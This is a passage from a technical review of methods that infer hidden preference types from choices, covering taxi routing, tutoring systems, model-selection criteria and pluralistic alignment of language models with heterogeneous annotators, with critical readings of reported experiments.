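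Snoswell and colleagues applied EM to GPS records of taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, from 2013 and 2014. Their road network has 292,604 segments, and 24 features describe the type of road, the number of lanes and the part of the city. Because the number of types was unknown, they first clustered the trips by their feature totals, using a method that chooses the number of clusters itself, and got about three. They then fitted three rewards to 1,000 trips and tested them on 8,000 others. They did this eight times with different random samples.

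The types that account for 85–90% of the data assign higher rewards to roads with higher speed limits, and most trips reflect a preference for routes through the north and west, where a large ring road runs. The remaining types assign higher rewards to the eastern suburbs or to roads other than highways. This suggests that a pooled reward would describe the majority's preference for fast roads well but would be wrong for roughly one trip in eight.

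Snoswell and colleagues interpret these groups as driving styles, but their model assigns a type to each trip, not to each driver. The same results could arise if nine drivers in ten always hurried, or if every driver hurried on nine trips out of ten. They also mention that a passenger may ask for the cheapest or the fastest route, in which case the type would describe the passenger's request. Linking each driver's trips would show whether drivers keep the same type or change from trip to trip.

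Some apparent tastes may also reflect where passengers were going. As Snoswell and colleagues define it, the model compares each recorded trip with all possible trips up to a maximum length, including trips to other places. A reward that favours the eastern suburbs could therefore describe passengers who live there.

The held-out scores compare different ways of starting EM, so they don't show what three rewards gain over one. The average negative log-likelihood of a test trip was 305.4 with random starts, 305.6 with clusters and best-fitting rewards, and 304.0 with clusters and average features, and these differences are within the margin of error. Starting from clusters and best-fitting rewards cut EM's running time from 198 minutes to 68. The learned rewards were largely similar whichever start was used, unlike in the grid world, where very different rewards had similar likelihoods.

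### Google Maps

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning also concerns routes. According to Rawat and Rust, Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate a route preference function with 360 million parameters. The function weighs traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24% worldwide. Rawat and Rust describe one preference function and mention no types of traveller.

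An improvement of this size shows that a reward learned from a very large number of people can be useful, but it doesn't show that the people are alike. Suppose 70% of travellers take the faster of two roads with probability 0.9, and the other 30% take it with probability 0.2. A system that recommends the faster road to everyone matches 69% of trips. If an older system matched 58%, the new one matches 19% more trips. But a system that was given each traveller's type, and recommended the road that type usually takes, would match 87%.

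More trips would not close that gap, because they only make the estimate of the average traveller's behaviour more precise. Extra parameters help if they capture details of the roads, such as a dangerous junction that everyone avoids. They can't represent lasting differences between travellers unless the model has some information about who is travelling. The success in Google Maps fits the earlier result that pooling preserves preferences that everyone shares, since few people enjoy traffic jams. It is weaker evidence about scenery or hills, where a cyclist who trains on climbs and a commuter with heavy bags may want opposite routes.

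### Students in a tutoring system

Tutoring systems record each student's long series of decisions, such as whether to solve the next problem or study a worked example. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, fitted hidden types to such records from a system that teaches probability. Apprenticeship learning infers how to act from demonstrations, and the offline kind does so without trying new actions on students. Islam's method, EM-EDM, combines EM with an existing method, energy-based distribution matching (EDM). It sorts the demonstrations into clusters with different rewards and learns a policy for each cluster.

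Islam selected 53 demonstrations from students who had learned a lot. EM-EDM predicted students' decisions better than other apprenticeship methods and two deep reinforcement learning policies. The core baselines include plain EDM, which learns one policy from all the demonstrations, so EM-EDM's advantage doesn't come only from the underlying algorithm.

The sample is small for a study of types. Islam used five-fold cross-validation, which leaves about 42 demonstrations for training in each round. If these were divided evenly into four clusters, each policy would be learned from ten or eleven students. The demonstrations also come from successful students, so the cluster sizes are weak evidence of how common each strategy is in a whole class.

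Islam also questions whether a student keeps one reward throughout. A second method, THEMES, splits each record into stretches and lets the reward change between them. It outperformed, on one educational and three healthcare data sets, the apprenticeship methods Islam compared it with. If rewards change, a model with permanent types can find types that don't exist. A student who asks for worked examples 90% of the time in the first half of a course and 10% in the second half would look, on average, like a member of a third, indifferent type.

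Islam's classroom trial used a policy learned with EDM, without the clustering step. Students made their own decisions, and the policy intervened only when its choice differed from theirs. They scored significantly higher on the final test than students using a version that chose among the same kinds of exercise without adapting to the student. They also did better than students using a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning on a much larger set of records. That policy overrode students' decisions more than twice as often. The trial is good evidence for learning from a few successful students, but it did not test whether dividing them into types would have improved teaching.

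### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type can only raise the maximum likelihood, since the larger model can always give the new type a share of zero. Analysts therefore require a minimum improvement. The two usual criteria choose the number of types $K$ that maximises

$$\ell_K-d_K\quad\text{(AIC)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \ell_K-\tfrac12\,d_K\log N\quad\text{(BIC)},$$

where $\ell_K$ is the log-likelihood of the best fit with $K$ types, $d_K$ is its number of parameters and $N$ is the number of people. A fifth type in the career model would add at least six parameters, five endowments and a share. With 1,373 men, the log-likelihood would have to rise by more than 6 to satisfy AIC and by more than 21.7 to satisfy BIC.

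A likelihood-ratio test can check whether adding one more type improves the fit by more than chance would. The textbook version of the test fails here because it assumes that the parameters have unique true values. If the extra type doesn't exist, either its share is zero and its reward can be anything, or its reward equals that of another type and their combined share can be split between them in any way.

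Hao and Kasahara (2025), in *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models*, derive the correct distribution of the test statistic for repeated observations of a continuous outcome, such as a yearly spending share. The distribution is that of the largest of several random variables, one for each existing type, because splitting any of those types can produce the false extra one. The analyst tests one type against two, then two against three, and stops at the first test that finds no significant improvement. They also prove that BIC chooses the right number of types with enough people, whereas the probability that AIC chooses too many does not fall to zero however large the sample is.

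They simulated 400 units with three observations each and recorded how often each method preferred three types to two.

| True types | AIC | BIC | Test at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, well separated | 46% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Three, two of them close together | 61% | 0.4% | 14% |
| Three, well separated | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AIC often finds a third type that doesn't exist, and BIC almost always misses one that resembles another. Hao and Kasahara suggest using BIC as a lower bound on the number of types, AIC as an upper bound and the test as a middle estimate.

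### When extra types absorb a wrong model

These criteria assume that the rest of the model is right. Hao and Kasahara use simulations based on Chilean manufacturers of metal products to show what can happen when it is wrong. If a factory buys the most profitable amount of materials, the ratio of its spending on materials to the value of its output reveals part of its technology. With normally distributed errors, their estimates give three types, with typical ratios of about 36%, 57% and 79%.

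One set of simulations kept three types but drew the errors from a more irregular distribution. With 225 factories observed for three years, the test at the 5% level indicated a fourth type in 32% of runs when the fitted model assumed normal errors, and in 18% when it allowed for the irregular shape. With only 50 factories, the rate was 4% in both cases. A larger sample makes this problem worse because the test has more power to detect that the model is wrong, and the only available correction is to add a type. BIC was more robust and selected a fourth type in 4% of runs under either assumption.

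The outcomes in these simulations are continuous, but a model of choices can go wrong in similar ways. The shocks may not follow the Gumbel distribution it assumes, its reward may leave out a feature, or past choices may affect present ones in a way it doesn't allow for. Suppose all drivers are identical and have no lasting preference, but each repeats yesterday's choice with probability 0.79. Over any two consecutive mornings, their choices have the same distribution as those of an equal mix of drivers like Ruth and Daniel. An analyst whose model leaves out habit would find two strongly opposed types where there is only one. In longer records, some drivers would switch roads once or twice, and the analyst might add intermediate types to account for them.

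Another test makes fewer assumptions, but habits can also make it give the wrong answer. It uses a table of the probabilities of each combination of choices in one period and choices in the other periods. The test estimates the table's rank, which is the largest number of rows that can be picked so that none is a weighted sum of the others. If each person's choices in different periods are independent given their type, the rank can't exceed the number of types. The test needs no formula for the errors or the reward, but it typically finds too few types. With normal errors and 225 factories, Hao and Kasahara's two versions of it found only two of the three types in 69% and 80% of runs. Hao and Kasahara therefore treat a result of two or more as strong evidence that units differ. But the table also has rank two for the identical drivers with habits, because their choices are not independent.

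Choices further apart in time can help distinguish lasting preferences from habit. In this example, a driver with a lasting preference makes the same choice on the first and third mornings 79% of the time, the same rate as for the first and second. For the identical drivers, agreement with the first morning's choice falls to 67% by the third morning and approaches 50% after a few weeks. Real drivers probably have both habits and lasting preferences, so the analyst has to let yesterday's choice affect today's within each type, as Kasahara and Shimotsu's six-period result allows.

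## Language-model experiments with constructed annotator groups

Researchers seldom know the true types of the people who compare chatbot responses, so they often construct annotators of known types. They give each group a rule for choosing between responses, generate comparisons with that rule, and hide the group labels from the method. Then they check whether the method finds the groups and serves them better than one pooled model. The engine and grid-world simulations follow the same logic, but here the rewards come from language models with up to eight billion parameters. Some experiments skip the search for groups and only test what to do once the groups are known.

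### Opinions from four countries

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion polls by country. Their simulated annotators come from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Each annotator chooses an answer at random in proportion to the country's poll results, and the program picks the rejected answer at random from the others. In one poll, 84% of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers, 13% opposed it and 3% gave no opinion, so a simulated Mexican chooses "support" with probability 0.84. The training data contain 48,000 comparisons, from 1,500 annotators who each answer 32 questions. The test data come from another 400 annotators.

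These data fit the assumptions of EM-DPO closely. In a comparison between "support" and "oppose", a simulated Mexican chooses "support" with probability $0.84/0.97=0.87$. This is a Bradley–Terry choice in which the reward of an answer is the logarithm of its poll share. An annotator's answers are also independent given her country. A real Mexican who favours using the army may also favour longer prison sentences, but a simulated Mexican's answers to the two questions are unrelated, so each country contains exactly one type.

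The researchers fitted four types with the language model Mistral 7B. They used the test data to select the fitted model that suited each country best, and measured how often that model gave the chosen answer a higher implied reward than the rejected one.

| Country | Country labels known | EM-DPO | K-means, then DPO | One pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 70.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 68.1% |
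| Indonesia | 74.0% | 71.5% | 71.8% | 73.2% |
| Mexico | 73.8% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| Pakistan | 77.9% | 76.7% | 76.5% | 75.4% |

The pooled model is more accurate than EM-DPO in Indonesia and Mexico. Weighted by country size, EM-DPO's accuracy is 74.2% and the pooled model's is 73.9%. Training with the true country labels gives only 74.8%, so finding the types could hardly have improved accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers has the higher reward, and a pooled model predicts this correctly wherever the countries rank the answers in the same order. If each figure comes from 256 comparisons, the number given in the experiment's settings, its standard error is almost 3 percentage points, about as large as the biggest gap between EM-DPO and the pooled model.

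EM-DPO does better than the pooled model on reward margins, the average difference in implied reward between the chosen and the rejected answer. Its margins range from 0.85 in Britain to 1.62in Pakistan, compared with 0.61 to 1.19 for the pooled model. Its margins are also larger than those of models trained with the true labels. All simulated annotators from a country draw their answers from the same poll results, so there is no hidden structure within the countries, although Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found some.

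A simpler explanation is that EM-DPO's implied rewards are on a larger scale. Doubling every reward difference doubles the margin without changing the accuracy, and it makes the predictions worse if the differences were already right. In the Mexican example, doubling would raise the predicted probability of "support" over "oppose" from 87% to 98%. The likelihood of the test answers would be a better measure, because it falls when reward differences are too large or too small. The test also repeats the training questions in new wording, so it doesn't show whether the types predict opinions on new topics.

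### Personalities with one answer each

The second experiment tests the proof that opposed types can't be recovered when each annotator makes only one choice between two options. It uses 990 short phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. Chidambaram and colleagues define three personalities by the weights they put on these traits. Annotators with the first personality (30%) like openness and extraversion and dislike neuroticism. Those with the second (30%) have the opposite weights, and those with the third (40%) value conscientiousness and agreeableness. Each annotator makes a single choice, from either two or three phrases, according to the softmax rule.

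| Method | First personality | Second personality | Third personality | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| One pooled model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |

The pooled model behaves as the theory predicts. The first two personalities' preferences cancel in two-option choices, so the pooled reward ranks the phrases in the third personality's order. It predicts the third personality's choices almost as well as a model trained for that personality, but it predicts the other two personalities' choices barely better than chance. EM-DPO with two options does no better than the pooled model on average, which also agrees with the proof.

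With three options, EM-DPO improves on the pooled model by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the improvement that knowing the personalities would bring. This gain is consistent with the earlier result that opposed types no longer cancel when people choose among three options. The third option matters less for assigning people to types once the types are known. Suppose a phrase is worth 3 to the first personality, −3 to the second and 0 to the third, and the other phrases are worth 0 to everyone. An annotator who picks that phrase has the first personality with probability 0.57 if there is one other phrase and 0.66 if there are two.

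The result supports the proof but is not a clean test of it. A choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two, so the third option could improve results even without helping with identification. K-means clustering of the chosen phrases, followed by DPO, also gained 1.2 points from the third option. The trait scores take only three values, whereas the theorem requires features that vary continuously. The experiment does not test linked two-option answers, which can also reveal opposed types.

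The scoring method also favours using several models over one. If four models guessed at random on 256 comparisons each, the most accurate would score about 53% on average. Two-option EM-DPO's accuracies of 51.5% and 55.0% are therefore weak evidence that it learned anything about the first two personalities. The K-means baseline had only two clusters, so it had fewer chances of a lucky match.

The experiment also didn't recover the number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues settled on four for both data sets, although there were only three personalities. Accuracy on validation data from each group showed no trend as they added types, and reward margins either peaked at four types or rose only slightly after that.

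### One policy for several types

A company that can't tell which type a user belongs to may want one language model that treats all types acceptably. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the model that minimises the largest regret. Let $\pi_k$ be the language model trained for type $k$ and $r_k$ the reward it implies. The regret of type $k$ under another model $\pi$ is

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi_k}[r_k]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[r_k],$$

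and the objective is

$$\min_\pi\;\max_v\;\sum_k v_k\Big([R_k(\pi)]^+ +\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

Here $[R_k]^+$ is the regret $R_k$ with negative values set to zero, and the weights $v_k$ are non-negative and add up to one. The maximum is reached when all the weight is on the type with the largest regret.

In the earlier example with options A and B, always picking A gives the minority a regret of 4, and always picking B gives the majority a regret of 2. Without the penalty, the largest regret is minimized by picking A a third of the time, which gives each group a regret of 1.33. This compromise does not depend on the sizes of the groups, so it would be the same if the minority were one person in a thousand.

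Minimising this objective directly takes a lot of computation, because the training program has to generate responses from $\pi$ at every step and score them with all the type models. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore use an approximation that takes less. They weight annotator $i$'s answers by $\sum_k v_k\rho_{ik}$, run a few batches of DPO, estimate the regrets, increase $v_k$ for the types with the largest regrets, and repeat. Each round fits a single pooled model to a reweighted population. They also describe a version without further training, which answers each prompt with one of the type models, drawn at random with fixed probabilities. Finding the best probabilities then means solving a small two-player game, which standard algorithms do quickly.

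| Largest regret of any type | Opinion data | Personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising the largest regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One pooled model | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Type models drawn with equal probability | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The approximation that needs less computation reduced the largest regret by 46% on the opinion data and by 17% on the personality data, compared with pooled training. Drawing from the type models with equal probability was worse than pooling, so finding types does not help a shared model unless the designer also combines them well. The table almost certainly measures regret for the fitted types, since it lists four regrets for the three personalities. The rewards also come from the fitted models. The figures therefore show that the optimisation worked, but not how much a simulated Mexican or Briton would gain.

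A designer can also focus training on the group whose choices the model predicts worst. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) does this with Gemma-2B on GlobalOpinionQA, using known countries as the groups and giving more weight to those with high losses during training. The method lowered the highest group loss and raised the lowest group accuracy. But a high loss does not always mean that the model fits a group poorly. Under the usual Bradley–Terry loss, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 for people who choose one response 55% of the time and 0.33 for people who choose it 90% of the time. The method may therefore give the most weight to the group that chooses least consistently.

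### Majorities and minorities in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues maximise the reward of the worst-off group, the max-min objective described in the section on pooled rewards. In a small experiment, they trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. A majority group (80%) preferred positive reviews regardless of length, and a minority group (20%) preferred short reviews regardless of sentiment. The pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min objective produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so this experiment involves little conflict between the groups.

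Their larger experiment uses GPT-4 to simulate the annotators and trains Tulu2-7B. It has three pairs of groups with opposed preferences: answers an elementary school child could understand or answers only a PhD student in the field could, concise answers or very informative ones, and friendly answers or unfriendly ones. Each group has 30 simulated users for training and 10 for testing. With two groups of equal size and two reward models, the all-or-nothing version of EM assigned every user to the correct group after the fourth round.

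The researchers also fitted a pooled reward to the first pair of groups while varying their relative size.

| Larger group : smaller group | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The average accuracy among the annotators, calculated in the last column from the other two, barely changes between equal groups and a ratio of ten to one. A developer who looked only at this average would miss that the pooled reward predicts the smaller group's choices worse than a coin flip. A pooled reward can be right for only one group on any pair where the two disagree. If both groups judged the same pairs, the accuracies in the first row therefore mean that even these groups agreed on at least 37% of them, perhaps because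 both prefer correct and relevant answers.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained language models on these rewards, then had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table shows the win rates averaged over the three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group (larger when sizes differ) | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled, 1 : 1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
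| Pooled, 2 : 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6 : 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10 : 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The smaller group's win rate falls steadily as its share shrinks, and it is lower at 10:1 than at 1:1 in all three pairs. The advantage of the max-min objective is less clear. The researchers report that EM learned its rewards from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fair comparison is with pooled training at 1:1. Max-min training is then ahead by 2.9 points on average, but the standard error is about 7 points for a win rate on 50 prompts and about 4 for the average of three. The larger gap at 10:1 reflects both the objective and the additional data from the smaller group.

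### Small minorities and a shared layer

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested the max-min objective with groups of unequal size. They compared two designs. One has a separate reward model for each group, and the other has a shared layer of features that each group weights differently. In both, the worst-off group's reward guides the training. One task again uses film reviews. The majority wants short reviews, and the minority's score depends 70% on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. The other task uses school mathematics problems. Both groups give correctness a weight of 20%, with the rest going to brevity for the majority and elaborate step-by-step reasoning for the minority. The table gives the minority's average score.

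| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

A max-min objective can't protect a minority whose reward is badly estimated. As the minority's share dropped from 20% to 1%, its score for reviews fell by 12% with separate models but only 5% with a shared layer. In mathematics, sharing a layer helped minorities of up to 10% but hurt them at 15% and 20%. This fits the trade-off between noise and bias described earlier, but the exact share at which sharing stops helping is uncertain. With separate models, the mathematics score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority's share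 rose from 1% to 5%, although more data should not lower the score. Differences between training runs are therefore probably much larger than the reported errors of 0.002 to 0.004.

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the group labels are known. Their results support sharing part of the reward model but do not show whether EM can find a 1% minority while also learning the shared layer.

### Training towards the average reward

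*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* takes the average reward as the target and tests the method that keeps only unanimous labels. The experiment uses HH-RLHF, a public set of chatbot conversations with two candidate responses each, and replaces the original labels with those of three equally common annotator types. The types judge only the length of the text: one prefers it long, one short and one in between. Ordinary training uses one label per pair, from a random type. For the unanimous version, the program repeatedly draws answers from all three types until they agree, and uses that answer as the label.

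With the language model Llama-3-8B, the unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. Each gain is 4.3 percentage points, or 368 more test cases. The pooled reward model was already right in about nine cases out of ten, so pooling did limited harm with these types.

The comparison does not hold the amount of annotation constant. Suppose the three types prefer the first response with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. All three agree in 13% of rounds, so at three answers per round, one unanimous label takes about 23 answers on average. Real annotators would also remember their previous answer instead of choosing afresh each time. The experiment shows that the method works with language models when suitable labels exist, but a study with real people could hardly collect labels this way.

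The correction based on pairs of answers from the same annotator was tested only on a small artificial problem, with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged in a circle. Average reward was highest at two points on either side of the centre, but ordinary DPO favoured responses at the centre. At the strength the theory recommends, the correction was already enough to make the policy favour the two better points.

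*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also builds types from political groups in Pew surveys of Americans. In one survey, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and chose from four answers ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, but Borda count, which determines the pooled ranking, put the third answer first, although it was no group's favourite. Across 1,519 questions, changing how often each answer appears in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 20% and the top answer in 9%. The analysis treats survey answers as if people were choosing between them, which is a strained reading of a question about someone's own plans, but it shows that realistic differences between groups are large enough for the sampling of pairs to affect the pooled ranking.

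### Conflicting labelling goals

The hidden groups can also be defined by the instructions annotators received. In the original HH-RLHF labels, half the comparisons come from people told to choose the more helpful and honest response, and half from people told to choose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, without labels showing which goal applied to each comparison. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

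| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, goal hidden | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled reward keeps most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scores the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. A harmful answer to a dangerous request often looks more helpful than a refusal, and the pooled reward has no information about when harmlessness should take priority.

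Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect such conflicts without finding the groups. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible rewards. In one version, response $y$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$, and the model predicts that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

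where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then calculate what fraction of the total variance in reward comes from differences between the responses' means. This fraction, $r^2$, was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the combined data. A second version, which allows distributions of any shape over a fixed set of reward values, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

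The drop reflects the conflict the researchers put into the data, but a low $r^2$ alone does not prove that groups exist. Annotators who answered at random would also lower it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count such noise as hidden context. The estimate also depends on the assumed form of the distributions, because without such assumptions one cannot tell lasting disagreement from randomness in anonymous answers.

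The ranges are still useful for training a cautious model. Suppose a risky response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The risky response has the higher mean but the lower first percentile, −2.7 compared with −0.2. Scoring responses by their first percentile reduced the preference for harmful answers to 20.3% in the normal version and 13.4% in the other, with helpfulness accuracy at about 66% in both. This resembles the max-min objective, since a response has to be acceptable under nearly every goal, but it doesn't require identifying the types.

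### Groups that suit the method

Most of these experiments make the hidden groups unusually easy to find. There are two to four groups, every member of a group follows the same rule, and the rules are often opposites. GPT-4, told to prefer unfriendly answers, probably does so more consistently than a person would. The algorithm is usually given the number of types, and when Chidambaram and colleagues had to choose it, they used validation data from every known group. Real annotators may differ only in degree, agree on most questions, and change their standards from one topic to another.

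Even under these conditions, finding types improved predictions only when the groups disagreed about which response was better. An experiment should therefore also check that the grouping itself produces the gain. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) includes this check for clusters of users in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Training that used the clusters raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%. The gain shrank as the researchers replaced more of the cluster labels with random ones, and it disappeared when all were random. The same control for EM-DPO would show how much of its advantage comes from having four models to choose from.

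A method can also succeed on planted groups when the original data contain little for it to find. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses response pairs from PRISM, a collection of real people's judgments of chatbot responses. The researchers removed the existing preference along one direction in the model's features and planted two groups with opposite preferences along it. Their method recovered the planted preferences at every strength they tested. On the unmodified data, giving each user a personal reward term did not reliably improve predictions of choices.

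## Preference data from real annotators

To find out whether real people who rate chatbot responses differ from one another as much as constructed annotators do, an analyst needs data that record who gave each answer. Ideally, the data also include several people's answers about the same pair of responses.

### Two data sets with annotator identities

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains judgments by 1,500 people from 75 countries. They wrote their own prompts, often about values or controversial subjects, and scored responses from 21 language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger data set, Community Alignment. Paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four responses to their own prompts and to a fixed set of prompts.

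| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Ten types would require 19 answers to the same question, and PRISM's median of 19 comparisons doesn't meet that bound because the prompts differ. No two people in PRISM answered the same prompt, so an analyst has to rely on a reward model to connect one person's answers with another's. People also wrote their own prompts, which may reveal their types, while EM-DPO assumes that prompts don't. Community Alignment avoids both problems for its fixed prompts. Its four-way choices also help, because opposed types don't cancel when people choose among three or more options.

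The number of answers per person also limits how accurately we can assign people to types. In the earlier example, the two types pick the more detailed response with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Even if we knew these probabilities exactly, we would misclassify 19% of people with 19 comparisons each, and about 5% with 67. The real error would be higher, because many comparisons have nothing to do with detail. *Drift* (2025) uses PRISM only for qualitative checks, on the grounds that at most 50 judgments per person are too few to build a reliable reward model for each.

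Other sources are less balanced. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, supplied 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, but *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) could keep only 131 of those users for a test of personalised rewards. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used Reddit TL;DR, a collection of judgments about summaries of Reddit posts, and removed workers with few answers, which left 40 people with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. That is plenty for learning each worker's taste, but 40 people are too few to estimate reliably how common a type is.

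### Disagreement about the same pair

Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two data sets in which several annotators judged each pair. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% of 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. These counts exclude pairs on which every annotator saw at most a slight difference.

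Zhang, Wang and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements and sorted them by cause. Length played a part in 38% of the cases from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, so some real annotators favour detailed or brief responses, like the annotators in this report's examples. Factual errors and broken outputs played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes.

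Their evidence shows how the responses differed, but not whether an annotator would make the same choice again. Random slips could produce as much disagreement. If all annotators had the same taste and each picked the worse response 12% of the time, four of them would disagree on 40% of pairs. Slips less easily explain the strongest conflicts, where some annotators thought one response significantly better and others thought the other significantly better. This happened on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

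Much of the disagreement among annotators never reaches a reward model. For HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, the developers collected three to five judgments per pair and kept the three that agreed most (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). An analyst who looked for reward types in the remaining data would underestimate how much annotators differ.

People can disagree without forming separate groups. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, most of which expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People's scores varied widely within every country but formed a single peak around the middle. The scores were also similar across countries, which weakens the case for using countries as types in experiments.

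The single hump in the scores is only weak evidence against types, because each score averages few choices. The researchers excluded choices of a default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so an American's score on one value dimension averages roughly three choices. Suppose half of all people pick the secular, balanced and traditional responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other half with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If each person made three choices, the scores would still form a single hump.

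### Small gains in prediction

The most direct test of types on real annotators is also the smallest. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used data from 21 Reddit TL;DR workers to learn a list of 16 numbers for each worker, along with a reward model. They used these numbers to split the workers into two clusters, then trained one reward model per cluster. They trained on 70% of the data and tested on the other 30%, and every worker in the test set also appeared in training.

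The pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two cluster models 53.2% and 52.7%. The overall gain is therefore between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points, whatever the cluster sizes. All three models did barely better than chance, so the pooled reward may have been too poor for adding types to help. The experiment also lacks a control with random clusters.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives each person a continuous adjustment instead of a type. He first trained a pooled reward model on PRISM pairs from 1,113 people. It chose the preferred response 64.0% of the time for 278 people it had never seen. He then modelled the score that person $i$ gives to response $y$ as

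$$\text{score}_i(x,y)=a_i\,r(x,y)+b_i+\text{noise},$$

where $r$ is the pooled reward, $b_i$ measures how generously the person scores in general, and $a_i$ how far apart she places good and bad responses. People with few ratings get values close to the population average, and people with many get values closer to their own data.

In a test on other ratings by the same 1,394 people, the adjustment reduced the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale, or by 8.6%. Most of the reduction came from correcting for generosity, since adjusting $b_i$ alone reduced the error by 7.5%. But accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because a constant $b_i$ and a positive $a_i$ can't change which response scores higher. The method corrects for how people use a rating scale, so its success isn't evidence that they want different responses.

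The adjustment became useful once a person had given about five ratings, whereas fitting each person separately took 20 to break even. On MultiPref, where annotators choose between responses instead of scoring them from 0 to 100, the error fell by only 0.5%. Raj reports much larger gains from relabelling the training pairs with the adjusted scores and training two language models on them with DPO, which raised pair accuracy on unseen people by 8.8 and 12.9 points. But for any pair that one person judged, the adjusted scores and the pooled reward rank the same response higher if $a_i$ is positive, so the gains probably come more from cleaner labels than from personal differences.

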